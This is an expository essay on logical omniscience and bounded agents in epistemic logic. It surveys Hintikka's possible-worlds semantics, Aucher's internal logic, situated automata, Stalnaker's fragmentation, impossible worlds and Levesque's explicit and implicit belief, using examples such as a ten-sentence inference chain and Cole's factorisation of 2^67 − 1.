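# Logical omniscience and the internal logics of bounded agents

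## Describing an agent's beliefs from outside and from inside

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one already believes. No person or computer has this property, because both run out of time and memory. Yet every agent has it in the standard theories of epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, whether the agent represents a person, a robot or a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the principal complaint against these theories is that they idealise human reasoning far too much. The standard theory of probability has the same problem with degrees of belief. Since the 1960s, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to describe bounded agents, which have finite time, memory and computing power. Many of these attempts give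 the agent an internal logic, which consists of a language and a set of inference rules that the agent itself uses to derive new beliefs from old ones.

A small program has ten sentences in its memory, p1 and the nine conditionals "p1 implies p2", "p2 implies p3" and so on up to "p9 implies p10". (Here p1 could mean "the first domino falls", and each conditional "if this domino falls, so does the next".) An engineer looking at the program from outside will probably say that it believes p10, since the ten sentences entail p10. Someone who inspects the memory will not find p10 there. Whether it ever appears depends on what the program does with the ten sentences, how fast it does it, and whether it runs out of time or memory first.

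The engineer has given an external description, an account of an agent's beliefs that need not match anything the agent represents or computes. External descriptions are useful for many purposes, but this one includes no moment when the program comes to believe p10. This chain example is therefore a fair test of any theory of belief. We can ask whether, according to the theory, the agent believes p10 and, if so, from when.

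### Sentences, consequences and proofs

A sentence in a formal language is a string of symbols that follows fixed rules of grammar and is true or false once the symbols have a meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, a sentence is a logical consequence of a set of other sentences if, by logic alone, it must be true whenever all of them are. The Open Logic Project's *The scope of logic* illustrates this with a murder. If either the butler or the gardener did it, and the butler did not, it follows that the gardener did it. A second argument has the premises that if the driver did it, the maid didn't, and that the maid didn't do it. It does not follow that the driver did it, because both premises can be true when someone else is the culprit.

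Consequence is a relation between sentences, and it holds whether or not anybody has noticed. In the chain example, checking every case shows that p10 is a consequence of what the program stores. The ten letters can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and all ten stored sentences are true in only one of them, the one where p1 through p10 are all true.

A proof, by contrast, is something that someone or something has to produce. It is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or comes from earlier sentences by an inference rule. An inference rule allows one to write down a new sentence based on the form of sentences already in the list. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which allows one to write down B given A and "A implies B". Applied to p1 and the first conditional, it gives p2, which with the next conditional gives p3, and the ninth application gives p10. A program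 that applies modus ponens once a second, always to the right pair of sentences, therefore has p10 after nine seconds. If it has room for only fifteen sentences and cannot delete any, it stops at p6. If it has no inference rule, it never adds to its original ten sentences, even though p10 is a consequence of them.

Soundness and completeness relate proofs to consequences. *Classical Logic* (Shapiro and Kouri Kissel 2000) defines both for ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". A system of rules is sound if it allows a derivation only where the conclusion follows from the premises, so no derivation leads from truths to a falsehood. It is complete if it contains a derivation for every conclusion that follows. Modus ponens by itself is sound but far from complete, since a program using only that rule can never get from p1 to "p1 or q". Completeness guarantees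 that proofs exist, but they may be long or hard to find, so an agent with a complete set of rules may still be far from deriving most of the consequences of its beliefs.

A set of sentences is inconsistent if a contradiction, a sentence together with its negation, follows from it. Suppose the program also stores "not p10". Its memory is now inconsistent, but the contradiction does not appear there until the program derives p10 at the ninth step. People often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing, and a theory on which agents see all consequences at once has difficulty representing this.

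A set of beliefs is closed under a rule if it contains everything the rule yields from its members. The program's memory is not closed under modus ponens at the start, since p2 is missing. A logically omniscient agent has beliefs closed under logical consequence, which is the strongest closure of this kind. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that recent work treats omniscience as broader than this one property, because a system's knowledge operator may be closed under logical equivalence, conjunction, disjunction and so on. A repair to a theory can therefore remove one of these closure properties and leave the others in place.

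### Aucher's coin and the modeller's point of view

Most papers on epistemic logic do not specify who is describing the agents' beliefs. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, makes this the main question and illustrates it with a story. Yann and Alice are in a room with a coin in a closed box, and neither of them can see the coin. While Yann is not paying attention, Alice opens the box and looks. Yann suspects nothing, and Alice knows this. An observer who saw everything will build a model in which Alice knows which way up the coin is, whereas Yann will build one in which she doesn't. Aucher compares this with a ball dropped from the mast of a moving ship. Its path is a straight line as seen from the ship and a parabola as seen from the harbour, so a physicist has to say which frame of reference is in use.

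Aucher distinguishes three points of view and claims that no others are logically possible. In the perfect external view, which he calls "divine", the modeller is not one of the agents, knows all the facts and has access to everybody's mind. In the imperfect external view, the modeller is also outside but has to rely on what the agents say and do, and so may be unsure or mistaken. In the internal view, the modeller is one of the agents, so her model has to include what the others believe about her, and she too may be mistaken. In *A logical formalism for the subjective approach in a multi-agent setting* (2007), Aucher had called these positions objective, imperfectly objective and subjective. Game theorists and designers of distributed systems mostly want the perfect external view, because they have to explain and predict what a whole group will do. A robot acting in the world under uncertainty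 needs the internal or the imperfect external view.

The models consist of possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. An agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world that the agent has not ruled out. If the coin is in fact heads up, the perfect external model of the story has three worlds. The coin shows heads in the actual world, which is the only one Alice considers possible. Yann considers the other two possible, one with heads and one with tails, and in both of them Alice is as ignorant as he is. Yann's internal model contains only these two worlds. Alice's internal model is identical to the external one, because she is right about everything. A modeller cannot reconstruct what happened from Yann's model alone, since it contains no trace of the peek, but one who has every agent's internal model and knows which side of the coin is up can rebuild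 the external model.

Aucher places standard epistemic logic on the perfect external side. He puts the best-known logical theories of software agents there too, and fairly objects that this is at odds with their designers' wish to implement them in machines. However, an internal model need not be a realistic picture of how an agent reasons.

"Internal" in Aucher's classification is about who builds the model. An internal logic, in the sense that matters most for bounded agents, is about what happens inside the agent: it has sentences of its own and runs inference rules on them, as the program with the ten sentences may or may not do. Aucher comes close to this at one point. He remarks that his modeller, whom he calls Y for "you", could have sentences in her mind in place of a model, and that she would then need a proof system to draw inferences from them. So he supplies one. It has three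 parts:

- every theorem of the standard external logic is also a theorem for Y;
- so is every sentence of the form "if Y believes φ, then φ", since from where Y stands whatever she believes is true;
- modus ponens.

Aucher deliberately includes no rule that leads from φ to "Alice believes φ", because Y has no reason to think that others share all her convictions. He proves that the system is sound and complete for his internal models. He also proves that φ is valid from the internal point of view if and only if "Y believes φ" is valid from the perfect external one.

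None of this removes logical omniscience. Yann can be wrong about Alice, but he still believes everything that follows from his beliefs. Suppose he believes the ten sentences of the chain example. Then all ten are true in every world he considers possible, so p10 is true in all of those worlds too, and he believes it. He believes it from the outset, and the model does not represent the nine applications of modus ponens needed to derive it. Aucher keeps his models finite, arguing that computers cannot easily deal with infinite structures and that human cognition is finite by nature. This does not remove omniscience, because the sentences true in every world of a set are closed under logical consequence whether the set is finite or infinite.

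In a closing remark, Aucher grants that omniscience is a problem for describing human-like agents, but he denies that it is much of a problem for designing artificial ones. His logic is decidable, which means that a procedure can determine in finite time whether any given sentence is valid. Artificial agents that reason by this logic are therefore "in fact logically omniscient", he writes, even if their deductions take some time. But Aucher also shows that deciding validity in his logic is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Every known method for such problems takes, in the worst case, time that grows faster than any polynomial. Decidability therefore doesn't show that an agent already believes every valid sentence, only that it can eventually work out whether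 a given sentence is valid, and it may have to act before then.

### Machines that manipulate no formulas

External descriptions leave out the agent's own sentences and steps. In the mid-1980s, several researchers in artificial intelligence argued that an agent can know things without having any sentences at all. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two conceptions of knowledge. On the view then current, a machine knows a fact if it has encoded that fact as a sentence in some formal language or can derive the sentence from others it has encoded. On the alternative, which he called the situated-automata approach, knowledge consists in how the machine's states are related to the states of its environment over time, and the logic belongs to the analyst.

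Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give an exact definition of knowledge for a system of several components in some environment. In a given state of the whole system, a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that component's local state is the same. For example, a component that has received the message "Hello" over a communication line knows that the line was up, because it could not otherwise be in its current local state. It doesn't need to have a sentence about the line in its memory. Fagin and colleagues are explicit that this notion of knowledge is external. A component cannot answer questions based on it, and the notion is meant for the designer who reasons about the system. In the same year, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*,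 applied the idea to circuits, starting from single gates and delays. The circuits need not store any formula, but knowledge defined in this way still obeys S5, a standard set of axioms on which whatever an agent knows is true and the agent knows what it does and does not know.

This definition makes the component logically omniscient, because if a fact is true in every state where the component's local state is the same, so are all its consequences, and so is every theorem of logic. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that this does not matter. A reactive system is a machine that continually interacts with a complex, unpredictable environment and must respond very fast. Its builders tend to rely on quick mechanisms from input to output. Some such systems keep no store of formulas about the world, and Seel considers only these.

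His account of what they know describes only what an observer does. The machine and the objects around it are deterministic automata, each with a public state that everyone can see and a private state that only it can see. The observer also knows certain public rules of the form "if this has happened, the machine will do that". At the start, the observer collects all the histories, past and future, that would look the same so far. As events unfold, the observer strikes out the histories that don't match what has happened, and then those that break a rule whose condition has now been met. When the machine makes the same next move in all the remaining histories, the observer can predict that move. If the histories did not always agree on what the machine should do in a certain type of scene, but now do, the observer may say that the machine has learned how to behave there.

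In Seel's formalisation, the shrinking set of histories has the structure of a possible-worlds model for a logic of knowledge and time, so the observer can describe what the machine knows without mentioning histories. Knowledge in this logic is closed under modus ponens and includes every theorem, as in the standard theory. But the machine, as Seel puts it, "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it". The observer carries out any long deduction and is the one who may run out of time. The logic has names only for the events that matter in the machine's interactions with its environment, so the observer need not attribute beliefs about number theory to a simple robot.

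The argument seems right for machines of this kind, but it works because the designer has already done the inference. Suppose a designer wires a circuit so that a lamp marked p10 lights up whenever a sensor marked p1 is on. An observer could truthfully say that the circuit knows p10 as soon as it knows p1, without taking the nine steps in between. The designer went through those steps, or something equivalent, before building it. This is fine as long as the designer knows in advance which chains will come up. A machine that receives ten new sentences at run time and has to answer a question about the last link can't rely on wiring for that particular chain. It has to process the sentences, and how much it can do before the answer is due depends on the machine.

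Seel foresees the complaint that he has solved the problem only for "dumb beasts". He replies that basing a concept of knowledge on behaviour alone is itself an achievement, but agrees that the real problem is people. He thinks omniscience troubles us because we expect people to be able to produce what they know when asked, and they often can't produce what the theory says they know. His example is the question whether Fermat's Last Theorem is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. He would leave such cases to future theories of how human communities build up mathematics, and expects little from designing further logics. Whether or not one shares that preference, his diagnosis applies to any agent, human or artificial, from which somebody wants an answer by a certain time. It then matters which sentences the agent has and what it can derive from them before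 the deadline.

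## Hintikka's logic of knowledge and its defence as an idealisation, from 1962

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced possible worlds into the logic of knowledge in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. G. H. von Wright had started the formal study of knowledge in 1951, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Hintikka's book as the foundational text of the field. The book's central idea, which Aucher's coin story illustrates, is that an agent knows whatever holds in every possibility it has not ruled out.

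### Truth in every world the agent considers possible

Logicians now state this idea with a structure called a Kripke model, which has three parts:

- a non-empty set of possible worlds;
- an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible when it is in that world;
- a valuation, which lists, for each atomic sentence (one with no smaller sentences inside it), the worlds where it is true.

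"Not A" is true in a world exactly when A is not true there, and "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. "The agent knows A" is true in a world exactly when A is true in every world that the accessibility relation links to it. The clause for belief is the same but uses its own accessibility relation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the clause with Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. A hen in the yard would cluck constantly, and a dog would never bark. There are four worlds, one for each combination of hen or no hen with dog or no dog. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the hen, so she considers two worlds possible, one with the hen alone and one with both animals. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only one of them has a dog. She knows that she doesn't know this, since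 in either world she would consider the same two worlds possible.

Logical omniscience follows from the knowledge clause in four steps:

1. Suppose that in world w the agent knows A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, and that B is a logical consequence of these sentences taken together.
2. Let v be any world that the agent considers possible in w. By the knowledge clause, all of A₁ to Aₙ are true in v.
3. A consequence is true in every world where all its premises are true, so B is true in v.
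4. Since v could have been any of the worlds the agent considers possible, B is true in all of them. By the knowledge clause, the agent knows B.

A logical truth is true in every world, including every world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows it, however long it is, without needing any premises.

The same result also follows from axioms. The necessitation rule turns any theorem A of the logic into a further theorem, "the agent knows A". The rule applies only to theorems, so the fact that it is raining does not make "the agent knows that it is raining" a theorem. By axiom K, an agent that knows A and knows "A implies B" also knows B. In the chain example, the agent knows p1 and knows that p1 implies p2, so by axiom K it knows p2. Eight more applications of the axiom show that it knows p10. The modeller, not the agent, takes these nine steps, in a proof about the agent.

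Philosophers disagree about several stronger axioms, such as the axiom that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Each of these corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation, and a modeller who rejects the axiom can drop the condition. But axiom K holds in every Kripke model, so no choice of accessibility relation removes omniscience. According to Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, the economist Robert Aumann's model of knowledge, which uses partitions instead of an accessibility relation, is equivalent and has the same difficulty. To avoid omniscience, a theorist has to change the worlds, the knowledge clause or what the word "knows" stands for. Hintikka later changed the worlds by admitting impossible ones with hidden contradictions.

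### Which closure principles are stronger

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, separates omniscience into seven closure principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The agent knows whatever follows from what it knows |
| Valid sentences | The agent knows every logical truth |
| Valid implication | If the agent knows A, and "A implies B" is a logical truth, it knows B |
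| Known implication | If the agent knows A and knows "A implies B", it knows B |
| Equivalence | If the agent knows A, and A is logically equivalent to B, it knows B |
| Conjunction | If the agent knows "A and B", it knows A and it knows B |
| Disjunction | If the agent knows A, it knows "A or B" for any B |

Closure under entailment is the strongest principle and yields all the others, provided that an entailment may have several premises or none. It is weaker if every entailment must have exactly one premise. An agent may know both A and "A implies B", but B does not follow from either sentence alone. To get B from one premise, the agent must know the conjunction of the two sentences. This requires a joining principle, by which an agent that knows A and knows B also knows "A and B". The conjunction principle in the table only lets the agent split a conjunction it already knows.

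Known implication is weak by itself. A program that applies modus ponens until nothing new appears will satisfy it and still lack "p1 or q". But an agent that also knows all valid sentences is closed under valid implication, because it knows every valid conditional and can use it. Closure under equivalence and the ability to split conjunctions seem harmless, but they can also combine in this way. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so an agent closed under equivalence that knows A also knows "A and B". If it can split conjunctions too, it knows B. A theory that gives up closure under entailment but keeps these two principles is therefore still committed to closure under one-premise entailment.

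Epistemologists use the word "closure" for a less demanding principle than Hintikka's. In Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, the principle is that if you know P and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q. This applies only to people who already believe Q on that basis, which Hintikka's logic does not require.

### The factors of 2^67 − 1

On this semantics, anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems, which Parikh calls absurd. The number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, makes a good test because different people believed different things about it at different times. The French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that it was prime. According to PrimePages' *193707721* (2005), Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, but without finding any factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole was the first to find them, as MacTutor's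 *Frank Nelson Cole* confirms, and published his work on factoring in 1903. The factors are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that year, Cole is supposed to have worked out 2^67 − 1 on one board and the product of its two factors on another, then sat down to a standing ovation without saying a word. The Mathematical Association of America adds that when E. T. Bell asked him in 1911 how long the search had taken, he answered "Three years of Sundays." Oxford University Press (2015) writes that he "reportedly" said this. The factorisation is easy to check with one long multiplication.

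That multiplication can be written out as a finite proof from the axioms of arithmetic, so the statement that these two numbers multiply to 2^67 − 1 is true in every world where the axioms are true. By the knowledge clause, everybody who knew the axioms before 1903 already knew the factors. Lucas knew in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime. Given the axioms, "2^67 − 1 is not prime" and "2^67 − 1 is the product of these two numbers" are true in exactly the same worlds, so in the model he also knew the factors, which Cole later spent his Sundays looking for.

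Mersenne's false belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime causes even more trouble, because there is no possible world where the axioms hold and that number is prime. If he believed the axioms too, the set of worlds he considered possible was empty. Every sentence is true throughout an empty set, so in the model he believes everything, including that the number is not prime. Parikh remarks that since people hold conflicting beliefs, we should be thankful that they are not omniscient.

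### Hintikka's reply of 1962

Early in *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka wrote that it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that a person knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from it, since he may fail to see that it does. But Hintikka kept his rules and reinterpreted them. In his logic it is contradictory to say that someone knows the axioms of arithmetic and does not know that 2^67 − 1 is composite. He called such a statement "indefensible" rather than call the person inconsistent, which in everyday life suggests irrationality or dishonesty. If somebody showed the person, by an argument he would accept, that the answer follows from what he says he knows, it would be irrational of him to keep saying that he doesn't know it. He could also have reached the answer alone by following the consequences of his knowledge far enough.

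This fits Mersenne quite well, because he would presumably have given up his claim after checking Cole's multiplication. The word was an odd choice, though. Roderick Chisholm objected in 1963 that the statement may be true, and that any fault lies with the person who neglected to draw the consequence.

Jago objects, more seriously, that no reading of "indefensible" will justify the logic. If the term depends on the arguments a person would accept, it does not match the logic. Almost anyone accepts at once that nothing can be red all over and green all over, but Hintikka's logic does not imply that everyone knows this, because it is not a truth of logic. The logic also implies that people know conclusions they could never be brought to accept, for example because the sentences are too long for anyone to take in, or because the person is an intuitionist, a logician who rejects some of the classical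 rules. If "indefensible" instead requires only that a proof exists, it matches the logic exactly, but then it only repeats that q can be proved from p and gives no reason to say that whoever knows p knows q. Chisholm had noticed this circularity, and Max Hocutt concluded in 1972 that epistemic logic understood this way is ordinary logic applied to the contents of knowledge claims.

Jago's argument succeeds, I think one has to concede, against indefensibility as a justification of the rules.

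It allows a more modest reading, in which the logic describes what is implicit in an agent's knowledge, whether or not the agent can access it.

### Ideal believers or a special sense of "belief"

The modest reading is enough for some purposes, such as the analysis of distributed systems by Fagin and colleagues, who ascribe knowledge to a component without claiming that the component computed it. A designer may want to prove that a component never sends its second message before it knows that the first has arrived. The proof depends only on whether the component's local state guarantees the arrival, so it does no harm that the component also counts as knowing the factors of 2^67 − 1.

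The idealisation does harm when a design depends on what somebody can work out. Some widely used encryption is secure only because large numbers are hard to factor. Under this definition of knowledge, everyone knows the factors of such a number, including an eavesdropper who has seen it, so the definition cannot express that the message is safe.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, the best-known defender of the possible-worlds account of belief, examined such defences in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He distinguished two ways of idealising. A theorist can use "belief" in its ordinary sense and apply the theory to ideal believers, who see every consequence of their beliefs. Or the theorist can apply it to ordinary agents and say that they "believe", in a special sense, everything implied by their ordinary beliefs. The work on distributed systems takes the second approach.

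People miss short inferences as well as long ones, so real believers are not close enough to ideal ones to make the ideal a useful fiction. Parikh cites a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

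Parikh also describes Jill, who really is omniscient, but only about three sentences, p, q and r. She believes p, and believes that q and r are either both true or both false. This leaves two combinations of truth values, and she can decide whether she believes any sentence built from the three by checking both, but she has to do the calculation. Stalnaker objects that the idealisation leaves out such calculation, since an agent that already has every consequence would have no reason to compute anything.

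Stalnaker denied that the problem goes away if we stop picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head, with p10 missing from the store. A machine he describes elsewhere, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length, shows why. The machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one of them is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Together, their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot act on this until someone adds a component C that combines them. Although the machine stores no sentences, it has information that it cannot use without C.

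### Ignorance of what a sentence means

Stalnaker nevertheless had a positive reason to accept closure. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that he held that to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true, and because P or something that entails P is true. If P entails Q, then Q holds in every situation where P holds, so a state that indicates P in this way also indicates Q. On this view closure is part of what belief is, and the task is to explain why people seem to fall so far short of it.

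Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* lists everyday evidence that people are not logically omniscient, such as saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change after miscounting it, and making a stupid move at chess. Stalnaker's first explanation of this apparent ignorance concerns language. If a proposition is just the set of worlds where it is true, all truths of mathematics are the same proposition, and everybody believes it. But people may not know that a particular string of symbols expresses it. On this account, Cole discovered that the string "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1" expresses a truth. That is a contingent fact about our notation, so Mersenne could be ignorant of it without being ignorant of any mathematics.

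The explanation has trouble with cases where language seems irrelevant. Bjerring and Tang mention Jago's objection that a chess player can overlook a winning strategy without lacking any linguistic knowledge. They also cite Hartry Field, who compared two impossible beliefs, that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with the classical tools and that a certain map needs more than four colours. Someone with the first belief reaches for a compass, while someone with the second reaches for coloured pencils. Their attitudes to strings of words don't easily explain this difference.

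Stalnaker himself saw a further problem. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that the rules lead from sentences that express truths to others that do. These are contingent facts about sentences, and it follows from them that every theorem expresses a truth. If knowledge is closed under consequence, the student knows that each theorem expresses a truth, so the problem of omniscience about mathematics returns as one of omniscience about sentences.

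### Belief in fragments

To close this gap, Stalnaker proposed in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person can be in several belief states at once, each guiding her behaviour in different circumstances. Philosophers now call these states fragments. David Lewis reported that he had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he had never brought them together.

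Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so the beliefs in it are consistent and closed under consequence. A person believes something, without qualification, if she believes it in at least one fragment. Suppose she believes p1 in one fragment and the nine conditionals in another. Each fragment includes worlds where p10 is false, so she does not believe p10.

Fragmentation thus blocks closure under known implication and the joining of separate beliefs into a conjunction. Closure under one-premise entailment still holds, because whatever follows from a premise is true throughout any fragment where the premise is true. If the person believes the ten sentences as one long conjunction, she believes p10. She believes every logical truth in every fragment, which is why Stalnaker also needs the explanation about language.

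Bjerring and Tang grant both explanations but argue that they fail even in combination. Suppose someone understands the ten sentences of the chain example and knows, in a single fragment, that each expresses a truth and that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B". In every world of that fragment, "p1" and the first conditional express truths, so "p2" does too. The same reasoning applies to "p3" and so on to "p10", so she knows in that fragment that "p10" expresses a truth. Bjerring and Tang call this result local omniscience.

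This may not seem so bad for nine easy steps, but two premises and the rules for two connectives, say "not" and "implies", are enough to generate extremely complex theorems. The case of 2^67 − 1 is worse for Stalnaker, because the few axioms that govern multiplication fit on a page. Cole could surely keep them in mind together with the rules of logic, and if he did, Stalnaker's account implies that he knew the answer before he started. The same problem arises in chess, since players do not lose their knowledge of the rules or the position while they are thinking about a move, a point that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports from an earlier critic.

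A defender can reply that the mind is more fragmented than this, so that even two premises and a rule never share a fragment. Bjerring and Tang answer that they know of no finding in cognitive science that supports such extreme fragmentation. Fragmentation this extreme would also remove any guarantee that people draw the simplest conclusions, although defenders of fragmentation generally want to say that ordinary people are minimally competent at logic.

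Bjerring and Tang's answer does not rule out a middle course. The fragment that guides the person's answers could take in one conditional at a time, so that she knows p2 at one moment and p3 at the next, which would reproduce the program's steps in the chain example. But the explanation would then come from whatever process moves sentences between fragments, which Stalnaker's sets of worlds do not describe.

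The other reply is that one can know a rule in general without recognising every instance of it. For example, students of logic often fail to see that a complicated formula has the form "if A, then B". Bjerring and Tang respond that people fail in this way when they do not grasp the form of a sentence, whereas the person in their argument understands all the sentences involved. Their response is convincing for the chain example, because one could extend the chain to a million conditionals, each as easy to recognise as "p1 implies p2", and nobody who had just read them would know the last link.

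*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* concludes that the explanation should come from how a system processes its representations. It describes a machine in which component A receives one formula, component B receives another, and component C computes whether the first entails the second. The machine can detect that s1 entails s2 and that s2 entails s3, but fail to detect that s1 entails s3. Limits on component C are enough to produce this failure, and the machine does not need separate belief states. The article does not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. Its machine resembles the program with the ten sentences, which lacks p10 at the start even though its memory is undivided.

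## Changing the description: impossible worlds, explicit belief and awareness, from 1975

Stalnaker kept Hintikka's possible worlds and explained people's apparent ignorance by their imperfect grasp of language or by divided belief states. From 1975, other logicians changed the model. They let the agent consider worlds where logic fails, replaced complete worlds with partial ones, or added a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. In all these designs, the modeller still describes the agent from outside, and the agent draws no inferences.

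### Worlds where logic fails

The proof that Hintikka's agents are omniscient assumes that a consequence is true in every world where its premises are true. Hintikka gave up this assumption in 1975, and the Finnish logician Veikko Rantala published a general semantics without it in 1982. In the version Halpern and Pucella present in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a model contains ordinary worlds, where truth works as before, and impossible worlds, each with a list of sentences. A sentence is true in an impossible world exactly when it is on that world's list. The list can be any set of sentences, so it may contain both A and "not A", or neither, or "A and B" without A. The agent still knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible, whether ordinary or impossible. A sentence still counts as a logical truth if it is true in all ordinary worlds, so the modeller's logic remains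 classical.

One impossible world is enough to block the inference to p10 in the chain example. Suppose the agent considers two worlds possible: the actual one, where p1 to p10 are all true, and an impossible one, whose list of true sentences contains only p1 and the nine conditionals. All ten stored sentences are true in both worlds, so the agent knows them. It doesn't know p10, p2 or even "p1 or p1", because none of these is on the list. To describe the program after three seconds, the modeller adds p2, p3 and p4 to the list.

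Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions are so well hidden that an ordinary person could overlook them, rather than arbitrary lists, and he argued that Rantala's "urn models" were suitable. The sentence "every number has a larger one" can be read as a claim about draws from an urn: whichever number comes out first, a larger one can come out next. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn stay the same between draws. In an urn model they may change, and someone who follows only the first few draws may not notice. This gives a principled account of why people miss consequences of sentences with many nested uses of "every" and "some". It doesn't help with the chain example, which uses neither word. "Implies" works in an urn model as it does in an ordinary world, so an agent that considers only urn models still knows p10.

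Halpern and Pucella remark that philosophers have argued at length about the metaphysical status of impossible worlds but have paid much less attention to how a modeller should come up with them. In their example, Alice does not know whether a number n is prime. She should therefore consider at least two worlds possible, one where n is prime and one where it isn't, and one of these has to be impossible. But if she understands multiplication, it is hard to say what the impossible world looks like. If n is composite, a world where it is prime must somehow lack the two factors whose product is n, although Alice could multiply them herself.

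Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe a situation loosely, without picturing impossible worlds in detail, and that the description allows some worlds that cannot exist. If Alice cares about k numbers, she starts with 2^k worlds, one for every way of labelling each number prime or not prime, and only one of them is possible. She then applies a test to rule out worlds she can easily see are impossible. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime but could not settle whether 2^24036583 − 1 is. If she puts more effort into the test, she can rule out more worlds.

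The same construction explains how impossible worlds can arise unintentionally. For example, a set of access rules might say that female students may play sports but female faculty members may not. A user who thinks through the cases by combining attributes freely will eventually consider a woman who is both a student and a faculty member. In that world, she is both permitted and not permitted to play.

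This approach handles Mersenne's case quite well. In Hintikka's original models, his false belief that 2^67 − 1 is prime made him believe everything. Now he can consider worlds where the number is prime and which his test does not reject, and in those worlds he need not believe that it is composite. However, the test is what explains his mistake, and the modeller has to supply it. Without a test or a similar restriction, impossible worlds are little more than lists of sentences.

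### Levesque's explicit and implicit belief

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, approached the problem from artificial intelligence, where researchers often spoke of a program's "knowledge base". In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) complained that nobody had adequately characterised the kind of belief this involves. He separated explicit beliefs, which the agent holds and can use, from implicit beliefs, which follow from the explicit ones whether or not the agent has derived them. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) credit him with the term "implicit belief". They point out that most people who can say whether 97 is prime have to think about it first. The longer people take, the less likely they are to claim that they knew all along, and they will say instead that they worked it out and now know it.

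Levesque's semantics for explicit belief replaces possible worlds with situations, an idea he took from the philosophy of language. A possible world makes each atomic sentence either true or false. A situation may support its truth, its falsity, both or neither. The rules for longer sentences are the familiar ones, except that they treat truth and falsity separately:

- a situation supports the truth of "not A" if it supports the falsity of A, and the other way round;
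- it supports the truth of "A and B" if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity of "A and B" if it supports the falsity of at least one;
- it supports the truth of "A or B" if it supports the truth of at least one, and the falsity of "A or B" if it supports the falsity of both.

"A implies B" is short for "not A or B". The agent has a set of situations, and it explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in the set supports its truth. A possible world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports. The agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world compatible with at least one situation in the set. A situation that supports both the truth and the falsity of some sentence is compatible with no possible world, so it does not affect implicit belief.

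In the chain example, suppose a situation supports both the truth and the falsity of p1, but only the falsity of p2 to p10. It supports the truth of "p1 implies p2", which is short for "not p1 or p2", because it supports the falsity of p1. It supports the truth of the other eight conditionals because it supports the falsity of p2 to p9. So it supports the truth of all ten stored sentences, but not of any of the letters p2 to p10. An agent whose set includes this situation can explicitly believe the ten sentences without explicitly believing p10, although it still implicitly believes p10.

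Other inferences survive. The rules above settle each of the following cases, where "no" means that the agent may lack the second belief:

| If the agent explicitly believes | must it explicitly believe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | A | yes |
| A, and separately B | "A and B" | yes |
| A | "A or B" | yes |
| "not (A and B)" | "not A or not B" | yes |
| A, and "A implies B" | B | no |
| anything at all | "C or not C" | no |
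| A | "A and (C or not C)" | no |
| "A and not A" | B | no |

The last row means that an agent can hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, which Hintikka's models did not allow.

Levesque also claims that his logic is more practical for computers. Suppose every stored sentence is written as a set of alternatives, such as "not p1 or p2". The agent explicitly believes a queried sentence of the same form exactly when that sentence contains all the alternatives of some stored sentence. It explicitly believes "p1 or q" because p1 is in the store, but it does not explicitly believe p10. A program can therefore answer by reading through its memory once, without deriving anything. No known method checks ordinary logical consequence that quickly in every case.

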